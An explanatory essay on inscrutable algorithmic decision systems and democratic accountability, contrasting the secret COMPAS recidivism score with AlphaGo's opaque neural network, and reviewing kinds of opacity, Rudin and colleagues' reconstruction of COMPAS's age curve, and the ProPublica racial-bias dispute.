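# Inscrutable Decision Systems and Democratic Accountability: COMPAS, AlphaGo and Public Power

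## What COMPAS and AlphaGo are, and why they are discussed together

Courts, welfare offices and other public bodies use computer programs to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who make them. Some of these programs are inscrutable, or opaque, meaning that a person with good reason to understand a decision either cannot find out how the program reached it or can see the whole calculation and still not follow it. This troubles lawyers and political theorists because citizens of a democracy expect the people who hold public power to explain how they use it.

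COMPAS and AlphaGo are stock examples of inscrutable decision systems. COMPAS scores criminal defendants by their risk of committing another crime. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, and in 2016 it beat one of the best players in the world. They are hard to understand for different reasons, and only COMPAS has any bearing on how a state treats its citizens.

The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. Prison, probation and parole staff use it to decide how closely to supervise someone and what help to offer. The information comes from the person's criminal file and from an interview or questionnaire. According to Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), written to answer agencies' questions about the product, the offender can fill in a questionnaire alone, or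 an interviewer can read out scripted questions or hold a looser "guided discussion". The software then produces scores from 1 to 10 for risks such as a new offence or violence. Northpointe's *Sample Risk Assessment COMPAS Results* shows these scores on a chart, above scores for needs such as substance abuse.

A risk score ranks a person by the predicted chance of some future event. For COMPAS, Northpointe sorted a large comparison group of offenders by their results and divided the list into ten roughly equal parts. According to its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a 4 means that about 30% of the group has a lower predicted risk than this person and 60% has a higher one. An 8 therefore means a higher predicted risk than about 70% of the group, not an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 8 and above "high". Judges see these scores, and one in Wisconsin cited them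 when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison.

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are short, but *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2026), notes that the board allows about 10^170 positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer can search them all. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) gives a game-by-game record of AlphaGo's five-game match in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 against Lee Sedol, whom Hassabis called the top player of the past decade. AlphaGo won four of the games.

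People still discuss AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which looked like a mistake to professional commentators. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. In a post after the match, Google put the chance that a human would have played there at 1 in 10,000. But Lee won the fourth game with a move at the same odds, so rarity alone does not set the program apart. Anyone can ask Lee what he saw. DeepMind's engineers could describe how they had built AlphaGo, and had published the design that January, but they could not give the reasons behind its strategies in terms that a Go player could check or dispute.

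### Algorithms, models and black boxes

An algorithm is a series of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as the method for long division taught in school. A model is a calculation that represents some part of the world, usually to predict something. Suppose an estate agent predicts the price of a flat as 50,000 plus 3,000 for every square metre. She would predict a price of 230,000 for a flat of 60 square metres. Her model has one input, the floor area, and two parameters, 50,000 and 3,000, which stay the same from flat to flat.

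The agent might choose those two numbers from experience, or she might give a computer the records of a thousand past sales and let it search for the pair whose predictions come closest to the real prices. This search is called training, though statisticians usually call it fitting. Training finds whatever numbers work on past examples, and nobody has to explain why a square metre should be worth 3,000.

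Her model is also a linear formula, meaning that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Here is an invented one for reoffending, with weights that have nothing to do with the real COMPAS:

score = 0.5 × (number of earlier arrests) − 0.1 × (age in years)

A 20-year-old with four earlier arrests gets 0, while a 40-year-old with the same number gets −2. Anyone who has the formula can see that the whole gap comes from age, and can argue about whether age should count for that much.

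A neural network strings many small formulas together in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up, and then performs one more simple operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero, before passing the result to the next layer. A toy network with inputs *a* and *b* might consist of two such units and a third that adds their results:

output = max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*)

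This gives the distance between *a* and *b*, which no linear formula can do. But the effect of *a* on the output is no longer fixed. Raising *a* a little raises the output when *a* is the larger number and lowers it when *a* is the smaller. A reader can work this out on paper for two inputs, but AlphaGo's network has millions of parameters, and training adjusted them automatically in billions of tiny steps. The computer scientist Michael Nielsen wrote just after the match, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, that a network of this sort gets good "for reasons no one really understands".

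Nielsen contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue judged a chess position by combining more than 8,000 factors, most of which expressed things chess players already knew. A rook, for example, counted for slightly less when a pawn of its own colour stood in its way, because the pawn limits where the rook can go. A chess player can understand that rule and disagree with it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) uses the same two programs to distinguish software whose logic people can evaluate from software whose inputs and outputs are all they can observe.

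An inscrutable system is usually called a black box, though whether it is one depends on who is looking. COMPAS is a black box to a defendant, who sees the score but not the formula, while Northpointe's statisticians can read the formula. AlphaGo's network was a black box even to the people who made it.

### A game and a prison sentence

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sets COMPAS and AlphaGo side by side. His paper opens with Loomis, whose lawyer could not question how the software had produced the scores because the company treats its algorithm as a trade secret. The judge who relied on them did not know either. A few pages later Chesterman brings in AlphaGo, as what he calls a trivial example of software that is opaque by nature, since even its programmers could not explain how it came up with its strategies. (The move he has in mind comes from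 the first game. Lee said afterwards that no human would have played it.)

AlphaGo's opacity does not much bother Chesterman. He says the program has "output-based legitimacy", meaning that a good enough result can justify a method nobody fully understands. A Go program only has to win. Medicine works partly this way too, since regulators will approve a drug on the strength of clinical trials even if it is unclear how the drug works. But patients are told the risks and make the important decisions themselves, whereas defendants cannot decline a sentence.

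Judges, on the other hand, must give reasons for their decisions. The law expects them to assess the individual in front of them, which Chesterman contrasts with predicting the most likely outcome from a large set of other people's cases. Appeal courts check these reasons for mistakes of law or fact, and in common-law countries such as the United States and England, only the legal basis of a decision binds lower courts. If a sentence rests on a number that nobody in the courtroom can explain, the appeal court has less to examine.

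AlphaGo's success is also easier to check, because everybody knows who won when a game ends. If a judge imprisons someone partly because of a high risk score, nobody ever learns whether that person would have committed a crime if free during those years. Northpointe does check its scores across large groups, and its guide lists a Michigan study of 25,347 people returning to the community from prison. Such studies measure how well the scores rank people in a group by risk, but they can't show that the score was right about Loomis.

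Chesterman concedes that courts sometimes tolerate black boxes, such as juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. He answers that a judge guides the jury and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. The answer is fair, but it relies on supervision by someone who does give reasons, so it slightly weakens the claim that every legal decision must come with an explanation. A defender of COMPAS could reply that a judge supervises the score in much the same way. The strength of that reply depends on whether the judge knows enough about the score to tell when it is wrong.

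### Where the two examples come apart

The worry for democracy is that if nobody can say why a public body made a decision, citizens cannot tell whether it used its power properly, and nobody can hold an official accountable for the decision. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that such opacity undermines the right of those in power to decide at all, because it violates what he calls the publicity requirement, which is that citizens must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so rightfully.

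Chesterman cites a Canadian survey in which many lawyers and judges regarded software like COMPAS as an improvement on subjective judgment. They did not think it especially reliable at predicting behaviour, but they liked it partly because using it made them less likely to be blamed for how a decision turned out.

Neither COMPAS nor AlphaGo quite fits the worry, however. COMPAS is used in decisions about people's liberty, but it is not a neural network. Northpointe's guide describes its two main risk scales as linear equations, in which a reader can trace each input's contribution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines algorithmic sentencing as one of its cases, attributes the barrier to trade secret law and argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess the tool's reasoning if the company gave access. AlphaGo does contain neural networks, but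 it governs nobody, and its baffling moves affect only the results of Go games.

People fear a system that combines AlphaGo's kind of opacity with COMPAS's kind of power. Chesterman thinks the complaints about COMPAS foreshadow what will happen as more complex software plays a greater role in decisions about people's rights. There is some incentive to use such software in risk assessment, since he reports that some studies have found machine learning (methods that train a model on examples) more accurate than the older statistics, though less transparent. A parole board that has to choose between more accurate predictions and a formula it can read will at least be tempted to choose accuracy.

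Lazar finds a milder case in GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI that in effect determines which requests it will answer. A refusal might come from a separate filter, the model's original training or a later round of adjustment, and Lazar describes the grounds as entirely opaque. This gives a company, not a state, a small power over each user, whereas AlphaGo had no power over people. AlphaGo's methods have since spread well beyond board games. Hassabis wrote in 2026 that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, use some techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero.

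Confusing the two examples leads people to expect the wrong remedy. A court could order Northpointe to hand over its formula, and a statistician could then explain it to the judge. The same order against the maker of a large neural network would produce millions of numbers that the statistician could interpret little better than the judge. For systems like that, Chesterman sees only a few options: to devise new forms of explanation, to accept that some machine-made decisions have none, or to keep machines out of certain decisions.

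## Four ways a decision can resist understanding

Four obstacles can keep a defendant from understanding a decision based on a formula. The formula may be secret. He may lack the training to read it (need for expertise). It may be too large and tangled for anyone to follow (intrinsic opacity). Or he may follow every step and find a rule that nobody can make sense of (nonintuitiveness). Several of these obstacles can apply to the same decision, so a court order to disclose the formula solves his problem only if secrecy was the sole obstacle.

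Jenna Burrell described secrecy, need for expertise and intrinsic opacity, under other names, in a 2016 paper on machine learning. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas adapted her list and added nonintuitiveness in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018).

### Secrecy

Secrecy makes a system inscrutable when an owner or agency withholds how it works. COMPAS is the standard example. Selbst and Barocas also include systems that people do not know exist. For example, consumers have never heard of many of the companies that score them, because those companies sell the scores to other businesses.

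Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a blog post about Burrell's paper, gives two reasons why owners keep their formulas secret. Competitors could copy a published formula, and the people it ranks could game it by changing its inputs to get a better result. Gaming is not always bad, since a borrower who pays off her debts only to raise her credit score still becomes a safer borrower.

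When a system is secret, only its owner and the people the owner chooses can examine it. A law or court order can end the secrecy without making the information public. The blog post suggests having auditors examine algorithms in the public interest, much as regulators examine medicines. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) weighs the risks to privacy and competition and concludes that, for now, only such oversight bodies should see everything.

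### Need for expertise

Publishing a program does not make it understandable to people who cannot read code. This kind of inscrutability, called need for expertise, affects laypeople but not specialists. Judges and governments have long called on experts in technical matters, so Chesterman sees no particularly new problem for the law. Philosophical Disquisitions also suggests that schools teach programming and that specialist journalists explain the technical issues to the public.

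A defendant who hires a statistician may never understand the formula himself, but the statistician can find mistakes in it and explain them to the judge, which is roughly what his lawyer does for him with the law. This remedy therefore works only for people who can pay for an expert or persuade a court to appoint one.

### Intrinsic opacity

Intrinsic opacity remains even for experts with full access, because the learned calculation is too large and tangled to follow. AlphaGo is the standard example. Selbst and Barocas describe rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test, which they take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person given some inputs can work out the model's output in her head, or at least tell which way it would move if one input changed.

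Four mathematical properties affect how hard a model's decisions are to understand. A linear model's output changes at a steady rate as an input increases. A monotonic model's output may change by varying amounts, but always in the same direction. A continuous model's output never jumps. Dimensionality is the number of inputs, and people cannot picture more than three dimensions at once.

Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system, described by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor in 1980, that was awkward in all these ways. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, but only 30 if they had lived there for between six months and a year and five months, so an applicant could lose nine points in a day. Those who had stayed between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. Applicants could not get back to 39 until they had stayed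 for seven and a half years.

Even so, an applicant who had the table could look up her own line and add those points to the rest of her score. A large neural network has no separate lines to look up, because the effect of each input depends on many of the others. Networks also learn intermediate features, some of which people have no word for.

Neither a court order nor an expert witness can remove intrinsic opacity. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the only remedy is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on opaque calculations. A new method of analysis might also help, if someone invents one.

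### Nonintuitiveness

Sometimes a person can state a rule exactly and still have no idea why it should hold. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive because intuition gives no guidance about them. They distinguish these rules from "unintuitive" results, which are surprising but easy to understand once explained, and "counterintuitive" ones, which are the opposite of what people expect.

Chesterman mentions an audit of a program that screened a company's job applications. The two factors that best indicated good performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Anyone can apply that rule, but it is hard to say why it would work, or whether it would keep working next year.

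Specialists can sometimes explain a puzzling pattern. One model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The researchers who found this knew enough medicine to see why. People with asthma watch their breathing, so they get to hospital sooner, and doctors there treat them faster because they are at higher risk. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed urgent care would have harmed people. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had linked skin cancer, instead of asthma, to a lower risk of death. Nobody would have known whether the link was an error or a discovery.

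A nonintuitive rule puzzles its makers as much as anyone else. Understanding it requires learning more about the patients or job applicants it applies to, and studying the program harder will not help. Insisting on causes instead of correlations is not enough either, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange.

People also invent reasons too easily. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas remembered a model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but relied mainly on snow in the background. Either animal in the snow would have made a convincing story, and they disagreed about which it was until they looked it up.

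### The same words with different meanings

These authors use overlapping vocabulary, and a reader who moves between them can easily go wrong.

| Kind | Burrell, in the labels of Philosophical Disquisitions | Chesterman | Selbst and Barocas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | intentional | proprietary | secret |
| Need for expertise | illiterate | complex | requiring specialized knowledge |
| Intrinsic opacity | intrinsic | natural | inscrutable |
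| Nonintuitiveness | no term | no term | nonintuitive |

"Complex" is the most confusing term because Chesterman uses it for systems that a specialist can explain, while Selbst and Barocas use it for models that even specialists can't understand. Selbst and Barocas also limit "opacity" to cases where people know that a system exists but not how it works, whereas Burrell and Chesterman use the word for every kind on their lists. "Inscrutable" can cover all four kinds, but Selbst and Barocas use it only for intrinsic opacity, which de Laat calls "inherent opacity".

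### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers of science met the same problem in computer simulations, such as models of the climate, which carry out far more calculations than anyone could check by hand. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave a definition that many of them still start from. In slightly simpler words:

A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that matter to knowledge of it.

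He calls a process *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so the question "Is COMPAS opaque?" needs to specify to whom and when. Loomis's score was opaque to him in 2013 but not to Northpointe's statisticians. It was not essentially opaque even to him, since nothing in human nature would have stopped him from learning the formula.

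The time matters because intrinsic opacity may not be permanent as knowledge grows. Scientists often run a simulation because they cannot solve the underlying equations exactly. Humphreys says the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea that human nature makes some processes impossible to know. Perhaps the best reading is that the old calculation would still be unmanageable, but scientists would no longer need it.

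In *Opacity thought through*, Claus Beisbart (2021) objects that the definition does not specify which elements matter. A scientist may well know what each step does in a simulation with a few large steps. Nobody can know every step in a simulation made up of billions of single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart proposes to measure opacity by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why the outcomes arise. Opacity then comes in degrees, as San Pedro also argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

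Humphreys's definition of opacity does not cover nonintuitiveness. A personnel manager can know every element of the Jared-and-lacrosse calculation, so the process is not opaque to her under that definition, yet she still cannot say why anyone should trust it.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a housing office scores applicants by a simple but secret rule. The office adds two points for unpaid rent and one for each past eviction, and it refuses anyone with three points or more. Only secrecy prevents people from understanding this rule, and they could understand it within a minute if the office published it. Outsiders might work it out by comparing enough results, though de Laat describes such reverse engineering as laborious and limited. A single applicant who knows only her own result has little chance of doing so. Until the office publishes the rule, she cannot be sure that it is simple or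 that secrecy is the only obstacle to understanding it.

Published tax software with a million lines of code is harder to classify. Philosophical Disquisitions counts messy code by large teams as intrinsically opaque, whereas Chesterman says that experts can in principle explain systems that many people have added to over the years. For one taxpayer's bill, Chesterman seems to be right. Only some of the lines run for her return, and a programmer can trace them one by one. Somebody wrote each of them to carry out a tax rule, so a tax lawyer can check whether it does. But if the programmers have retired without leaving notes, and every repair since then has had side effects elsewhere, tracing a single return might take months. It therefore helps to treat opacity as a matter of degree, some of which better workmanship can remove. Beisbart cites Newman's argument that people who build simulations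 may be able to avoid opacity by constructing the software appropriately.

When the makers of a large neural network publish it in full, anyone with a powerful enough computer can reproduce an output, and an expert can check any multiplication. Each step is public and simple, but nobody can briefly explain what all the steps do together. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a mountain of tape, and a reader would not know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it. Physicists at least knew to look for temperature, because they had the idea before they had computers, but nobody has a ready list of ideas to look for in a network that predicts crime.

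Not every neural network is intrinsically opaque. A toy network of three units is easy to follow, but networks become harder to follow as they grow larger and more tangled. A better method of analysis could move some networks out of the intrinsically opaque category.

Finally, suppose a parole board publishes a short formula that adds two points for living in a certain postcode, and nobody knows why people there reoffend more often. The board has nothing left to disclose, and an expert can only confirm that the pattern appears in the records. The cause might be poverty, heavier policing that turns more offences into arrests, or something nobody has thought of. A criminologist might find out, but the board has to decide what to do with the rule in the meantime.

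Selbst and Barocas find that technical researchers tend to throw out strange rules that are plainly wrong and keep those that are merely puzzling, whereas some legal scholars would keep only rules that make sense. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a hiring model that relies on applicants' taste in music, which is related to both job performance and membership in a legally protected group. If the employer cannot explain why musical taste is related to job performance, Grimmelmann and Westreich would presume that the model is really picking out members of the group. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown and innocent trait might explain the link.

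That could well happen, and the employer would then lose a rule that worked. But the presumption leaves finding out to the party that wants to use the rule, which seems fair for a parole board. Postcodes can easily stand in for race, and a prisoner is in no position to commission research on his neighbourhood.

### Is any system wholly inscrutable?

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) thinks that talk of black boxes makes it too easy for people to avoid responsibility. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, choose one design over others, and decide that it works well enough to use. Whoever decided this had some reason, and outsiders can ask what it was.

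Kroll uses two terms from logic to distinguish ways of understanding a system. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule, such as "the even numbers between 1 and 9", while an extensional definition lists the members, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a program comes from its goals, its specification, the designs its makers rejected and the tests they ran. Extensional understanding comes from its inputs, its outputs and their effects on people. Auditors can sometimes study the outputs and effects even when the owner will not discuss the design.

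Through such an inquiry, investigators could learn who ordered the published neural network, which past cases it was trained on, whether a simpler model did nearly as well, and how often it is wrong about different groups of people. They would not have to interpret any of its parameters. Kroll points out that aircraft are complex too, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, but the law still punishes them when their care falls below a proper standard. Kroll wants to treat the use of inadequate software as malpractice too.

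Kroll imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to be creditworthy. He says reviewers should reject the model, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy and a borrower could buy a suit to fool it. By the same reasoning, he would presumably want a parole board that uses the postcode rule to show that its postcode points reflect some real cause of reoffending.

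He admits that it is generally difficult to understand how learned models work. But he calls this barrier illusory, because somebody chose to apply the technique without working out what the results should capture, perhaps out of laziness. This confuses blame with understanding. An agency that buys an unreadable model when it could have had a readable one deserves blame, but blaming the agency does not make the model easier to read.

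People affected by a system's decision often want to know why they got that result, not only why the system exists. Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's payments because a neural network marked her claim as probable fraud. The office then publishes everything that Kroll asks for. The program's purpose is to catch false claims, its training data came from ten years of investigations, and in tests nine out of ten of the claims it marked were false. She now knows why the office wanted the program, but not whether it marked her claim because of her address, a mistyped income figure, or some combination of facts that has no name. If hers is the one marked claim in ten that is honest, she cannot use the test results to prove it.

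Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that what counts as an adequate explanation depends on who needs it and what for. A legislator deciding whether to keep funding the program needs to know its purpose and error rate, while the woman needs something she can use in an appeal. Lazar holds that people who face an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons behind it and mount a defence. But his argument is mainly about what the powerful owe the political community as a whole, and Kroll's records would do much to meet that duty.

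Kroll rejects an individual right to explanation. He warns that a program can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and that people tend to believe a machine's output. Individual explanations also do not reveal patterns across groups. Every refused applicant might receive a sensible reason while nobody notices that most of them belong to the same minority. These are good reasons not to rely on individual explanations alone, but they do not show that the woman does not need one.

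He does note that people commonly review the inputs and outputs of individual decisions to correct errors, and that American credit law gives consumers a right to such a review. A similar check at the welfare office would probably catch a mistyped income. It would not help her if every fact in the file were correct and she disputed the network's conclusion.

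## COMPAS: a short formula kept secret

The formula for COMPAS's violent reoffending score fits on one line. Northpointe has published it in its guide for practitioners but has withheld the numbers needed to calculate a score.

### From questionnaire to score

A COMPAS assessment collects up to 137 items about a person, such as the number of times he has gone to jail for 30 days or more. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* mentions items on whether his parents have ever been in jail or prison and how many of his friends take illegal drugs.

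The software combines some of these items into subscales, each of which is a single number for one subject. It then puts the subscales and two ages into a linear formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, quote the guide's equation for the violence score. With a number added to each weight, it amounts to this:

violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × past violence + w₄ × work and schooling + w₅ × past noncompliance

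The five weights, w₁ to w₅, may all be different. Because of the minus signs, a person scores lower the older he is now and the older he was at his first arrest. The other inputs can only raise the score. "Noncompliance" includes being on probation at the time of the offence. The score for reoffending of any kind has the same structure, but replaces the violence and noncompliance subscales with ones for criminal involvement and substance abuse.

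Suppose the weights were 0.05 for age, 0.02 for age at first arrest, 0.3 for violence, 0.1 for vocation and education, and 0.2 for noncompliance (all invented numbers). A man of 30, first arrested at 20, has values of 2, 4 and 1 on the last three subscales. His raw score is −1.5 − 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2, or −0.7. To interpret that number, the software compares it with the raw scores of a local population. If 62% of them are lower, he gets a 7 out of 10. In a county where raw scores tend to be higher, the same answers might give him a 5.

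Northpointe withholds the weights and the method for turning items into subscale scores. Its guide lists only which items belong to which subscale, so a defendant can learn that a history of violence counts against him but not whether it counts more than being 22. The substance-abuse subscale includes a question about whether he might benefit from drug treatment. Answering "yes" presumably raises his risk score, but he cannot find out by how much before he answers.

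In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called critics' figure of 137 inputs "highly misleading", because the vast majority of the items measure a person's needs and the risk assessment has only six inputs. Part of the disagreement is about how to count, since the three subscales in the violence formula draw on 9, 12 and 5 items, 26 in total. The company probably counts each subscale as one input, although by that count the published violence formula has five inputs, not six.

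Agencies have used COMPAS at many stages of the criminal process. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) covers one part of a suite of software for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, studied the COMPAS scores of 16,303 people who began probation in 2009. It is harder to establish which agencies use COMPAS in 2026, though *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper from August 2025, still describes it as one of the more prominent tools of its kind.

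Most of the research that made COMPAS famous concerns much older scores from one county, Broward in Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial.

### Working out the age curve from outside

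Rudin and her co-authors used the Broward data to try to recover part of the secret formula. The data include people's scores, ages and criminal records, but not their answers about work, education and drugs. These gaps undermine the obvious method, which is to fit a model that predicts scores from age and criminal record. If young people are more likely to be out of work, the model's estimate for age would include some of the effect of unemployment.

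They looked at the lowest scores instead. On a chart that plots every defendant's raw score against age, the lowest dot at each age should belong to somebody who has only just been arrested for the first time and has the minimum on every subscale. Nothing has raised this person's score, so it consists of the age terms alone. Joining the lowest dots then shows how the score changes with age, even though most of the other inputs are unknown.

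This works only if the formula adds its terms together, so that age does not alter the effect of, say, a violent record, and if nothing except the two ages can lower a score. The data must also contain, at most ages, at least one person with the minimum on every subscale. The researchers could check this fully for criminal involvement, and partly for violence and noncompliance. They had none of the 22 items on vocation, education and substance abuse, but they thought the least risky answers to those items were common enough.

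If the published equation were exact, the lowest dots would lie on a straight line. They lie on a curve that falls steeply among the young and flattens out later. The researchers approximated it with three straight pieces. For the general score, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, an earlier version of the paper, gave these:

- up to age 33.26: −0.056 × age − 0.179
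- from 33.26 to 50.02: −0.032 × age − 0.963
- above 50.02: −0.021 × age − 1.541

| Age | Calculation | Contribution to the raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.056 × 20 − 0.179 | −1.299 |
| 40 | −0.032 × 40 − 0.963 | −2.243 |
| 60 | −0.021 × 60 − 1.541 | −2.801 |

Aging from 20 to 40 lowers the score by 0.944, but aging from 40 to 60 lowers it by only 0.558. On a straight line the two drops would be equal. In the 2020 version the drops are slightly different, at 0.980 and 0.513. The curve for the violence score bends more sharply. Each year up to about age 22 lowers that score by 0.205, while each year after 48 lowers it by 0.026.

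Rudin and colleagues call this a conjecture that they cannot verify, because only the designers of COMPAS can see the real formula. It could be wrong because few 20-year-olds have finished their training and found steady work. If no 20-year-old in the data had the minimum score for vocation and education, the lowest dot at that age would sit too high, and a straight line could look like a curve.

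After subtracting the age curve, they tried to predict what was left of each score from the person's criminal record, with little success. They concluded that COMPAS seems to depend only weakly on criminal history. This conclusion is much less secure than the age curve, because they may have combined the items differently from the county.

### The company's answer

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe published a commentary on the reconstruction. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote it at length in their reply, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company said the researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" for a complete technical one. It said the guide was for practitioners and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope.

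Rudin and colleagues answered that the description is an equation, and that practitioners and reporters might well read it as they had. They also took the company's remark to mean that COMPAS may transform age before weighting it, as they had conjectured. The company did not publish the transformation, so the remark is evidence for a curve but cannot confirm its exact shape.

Jackson and Mendoza made a more useful criticism of the researchers' work on criminal records. The researchers had counted charges, but COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they grouped charges from the same date into a single arrest, they found a somewhat clearer pattern, and now thought that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history. They also accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items, but asked why the company needs to collect private facts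 such as whether someone's mother has ever been arrested.

The company also denied that COMPAS is secret in the way critics suppose. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using it has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. But that access does not help the person being scored, and it did not help the judge who sentenced Loomis.

A judge's ignorance of the formula can distort a sentence. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but it raises a defendant's COMPAS risk score. A judge who knew how much of a 19-year-old's score came from his age could decide whether to discount that part. Without the weights, she cannot tell whether a high score reflects anything besides his age.

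The company said its model was a logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an event. The researchers replied that, if so, the company had gone to great trouble in court to protect something quite ordinary. They added that the company was now trying to make the model public under a patent, which they called a big change.

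### The dispute over racial bias

In 2016, ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe had given the reporters the basics of the formula but not the calculations, so they studied the scores by checking which defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
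|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher score, against 23% of white defendants. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, against 28% of Black defendants.

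Northpointe rejected the accusation in *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Predictive parity means that people with the same score pose about the same risk, whatever their race. ProPublica's own table partly supports this defence, since among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown that COMPAS was racially biased.

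Both sets of percentages can be right because the two groups had different rates of new arrests, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. A hypothetical score shows how this works. In every group, 60% of people with a high score reoffend, and 30% of people with a low score do. In a group of 100 with 50 high scores, 55 people do not reoffend, and 20 of them (36%) had a high score. In another group of 100 with 20 high scores, 64 people do not reoffend, and 8 of them (12.5%) had a high score. The score is equally reliable in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are almost three times as likely to get a high score in the first group.

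Neither side needed the secret formula for any of this. ProPublica did need it for a separate claim, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record who were equally likely to reoffend. (This figure is unrelated to the earlier 45%.) ProPublica calculated it with its own logistic regression. Without the formula, it had to guess how COMPAS uses age, so it grouped people as under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

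If the reconstruction is right, those groups are too broad. ProPublica's regression for the violence score, which produced an even larger racial gap of 77%, put 18-year-olds and 24-year-olds in the same age group. On the reconstructed curve, age alone makes their violence scores differ by about 0.92. Rudin and colleagues found that the median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each of ProPublica's age groups, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

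The researchers then tested whether race helped to predict the part of the scores that remained after they removed the age curve. It helped very little. With one of their better methods, adding race reduced the typical error for the general score from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, apart from race's links with age and criminal history. This is reasonable, though average error can change only slightly even when there is a modest difference between groups. The researchers also lacked the answers about work and education, which they thought were closely related to race.

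None of this changes the four error rates, which come from counting people and do not depend on how the formula works. Rudin and her co-authors still think the error rates are poor evidence of bias. They tried a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white ones. Anyone can see that this rule ignores race and can argue about whether using age is fair. But the gap for COMPAS was about 22 points, so age alone would explain only about half of it. The researchers suggest that criminal history could account for the rest.

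But they go too far when they call ProPublica's comparison of error rates invalid. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score. Whether that is unjust depends on what a county may fairly hold against people, and on whether arrests measure crime well where police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

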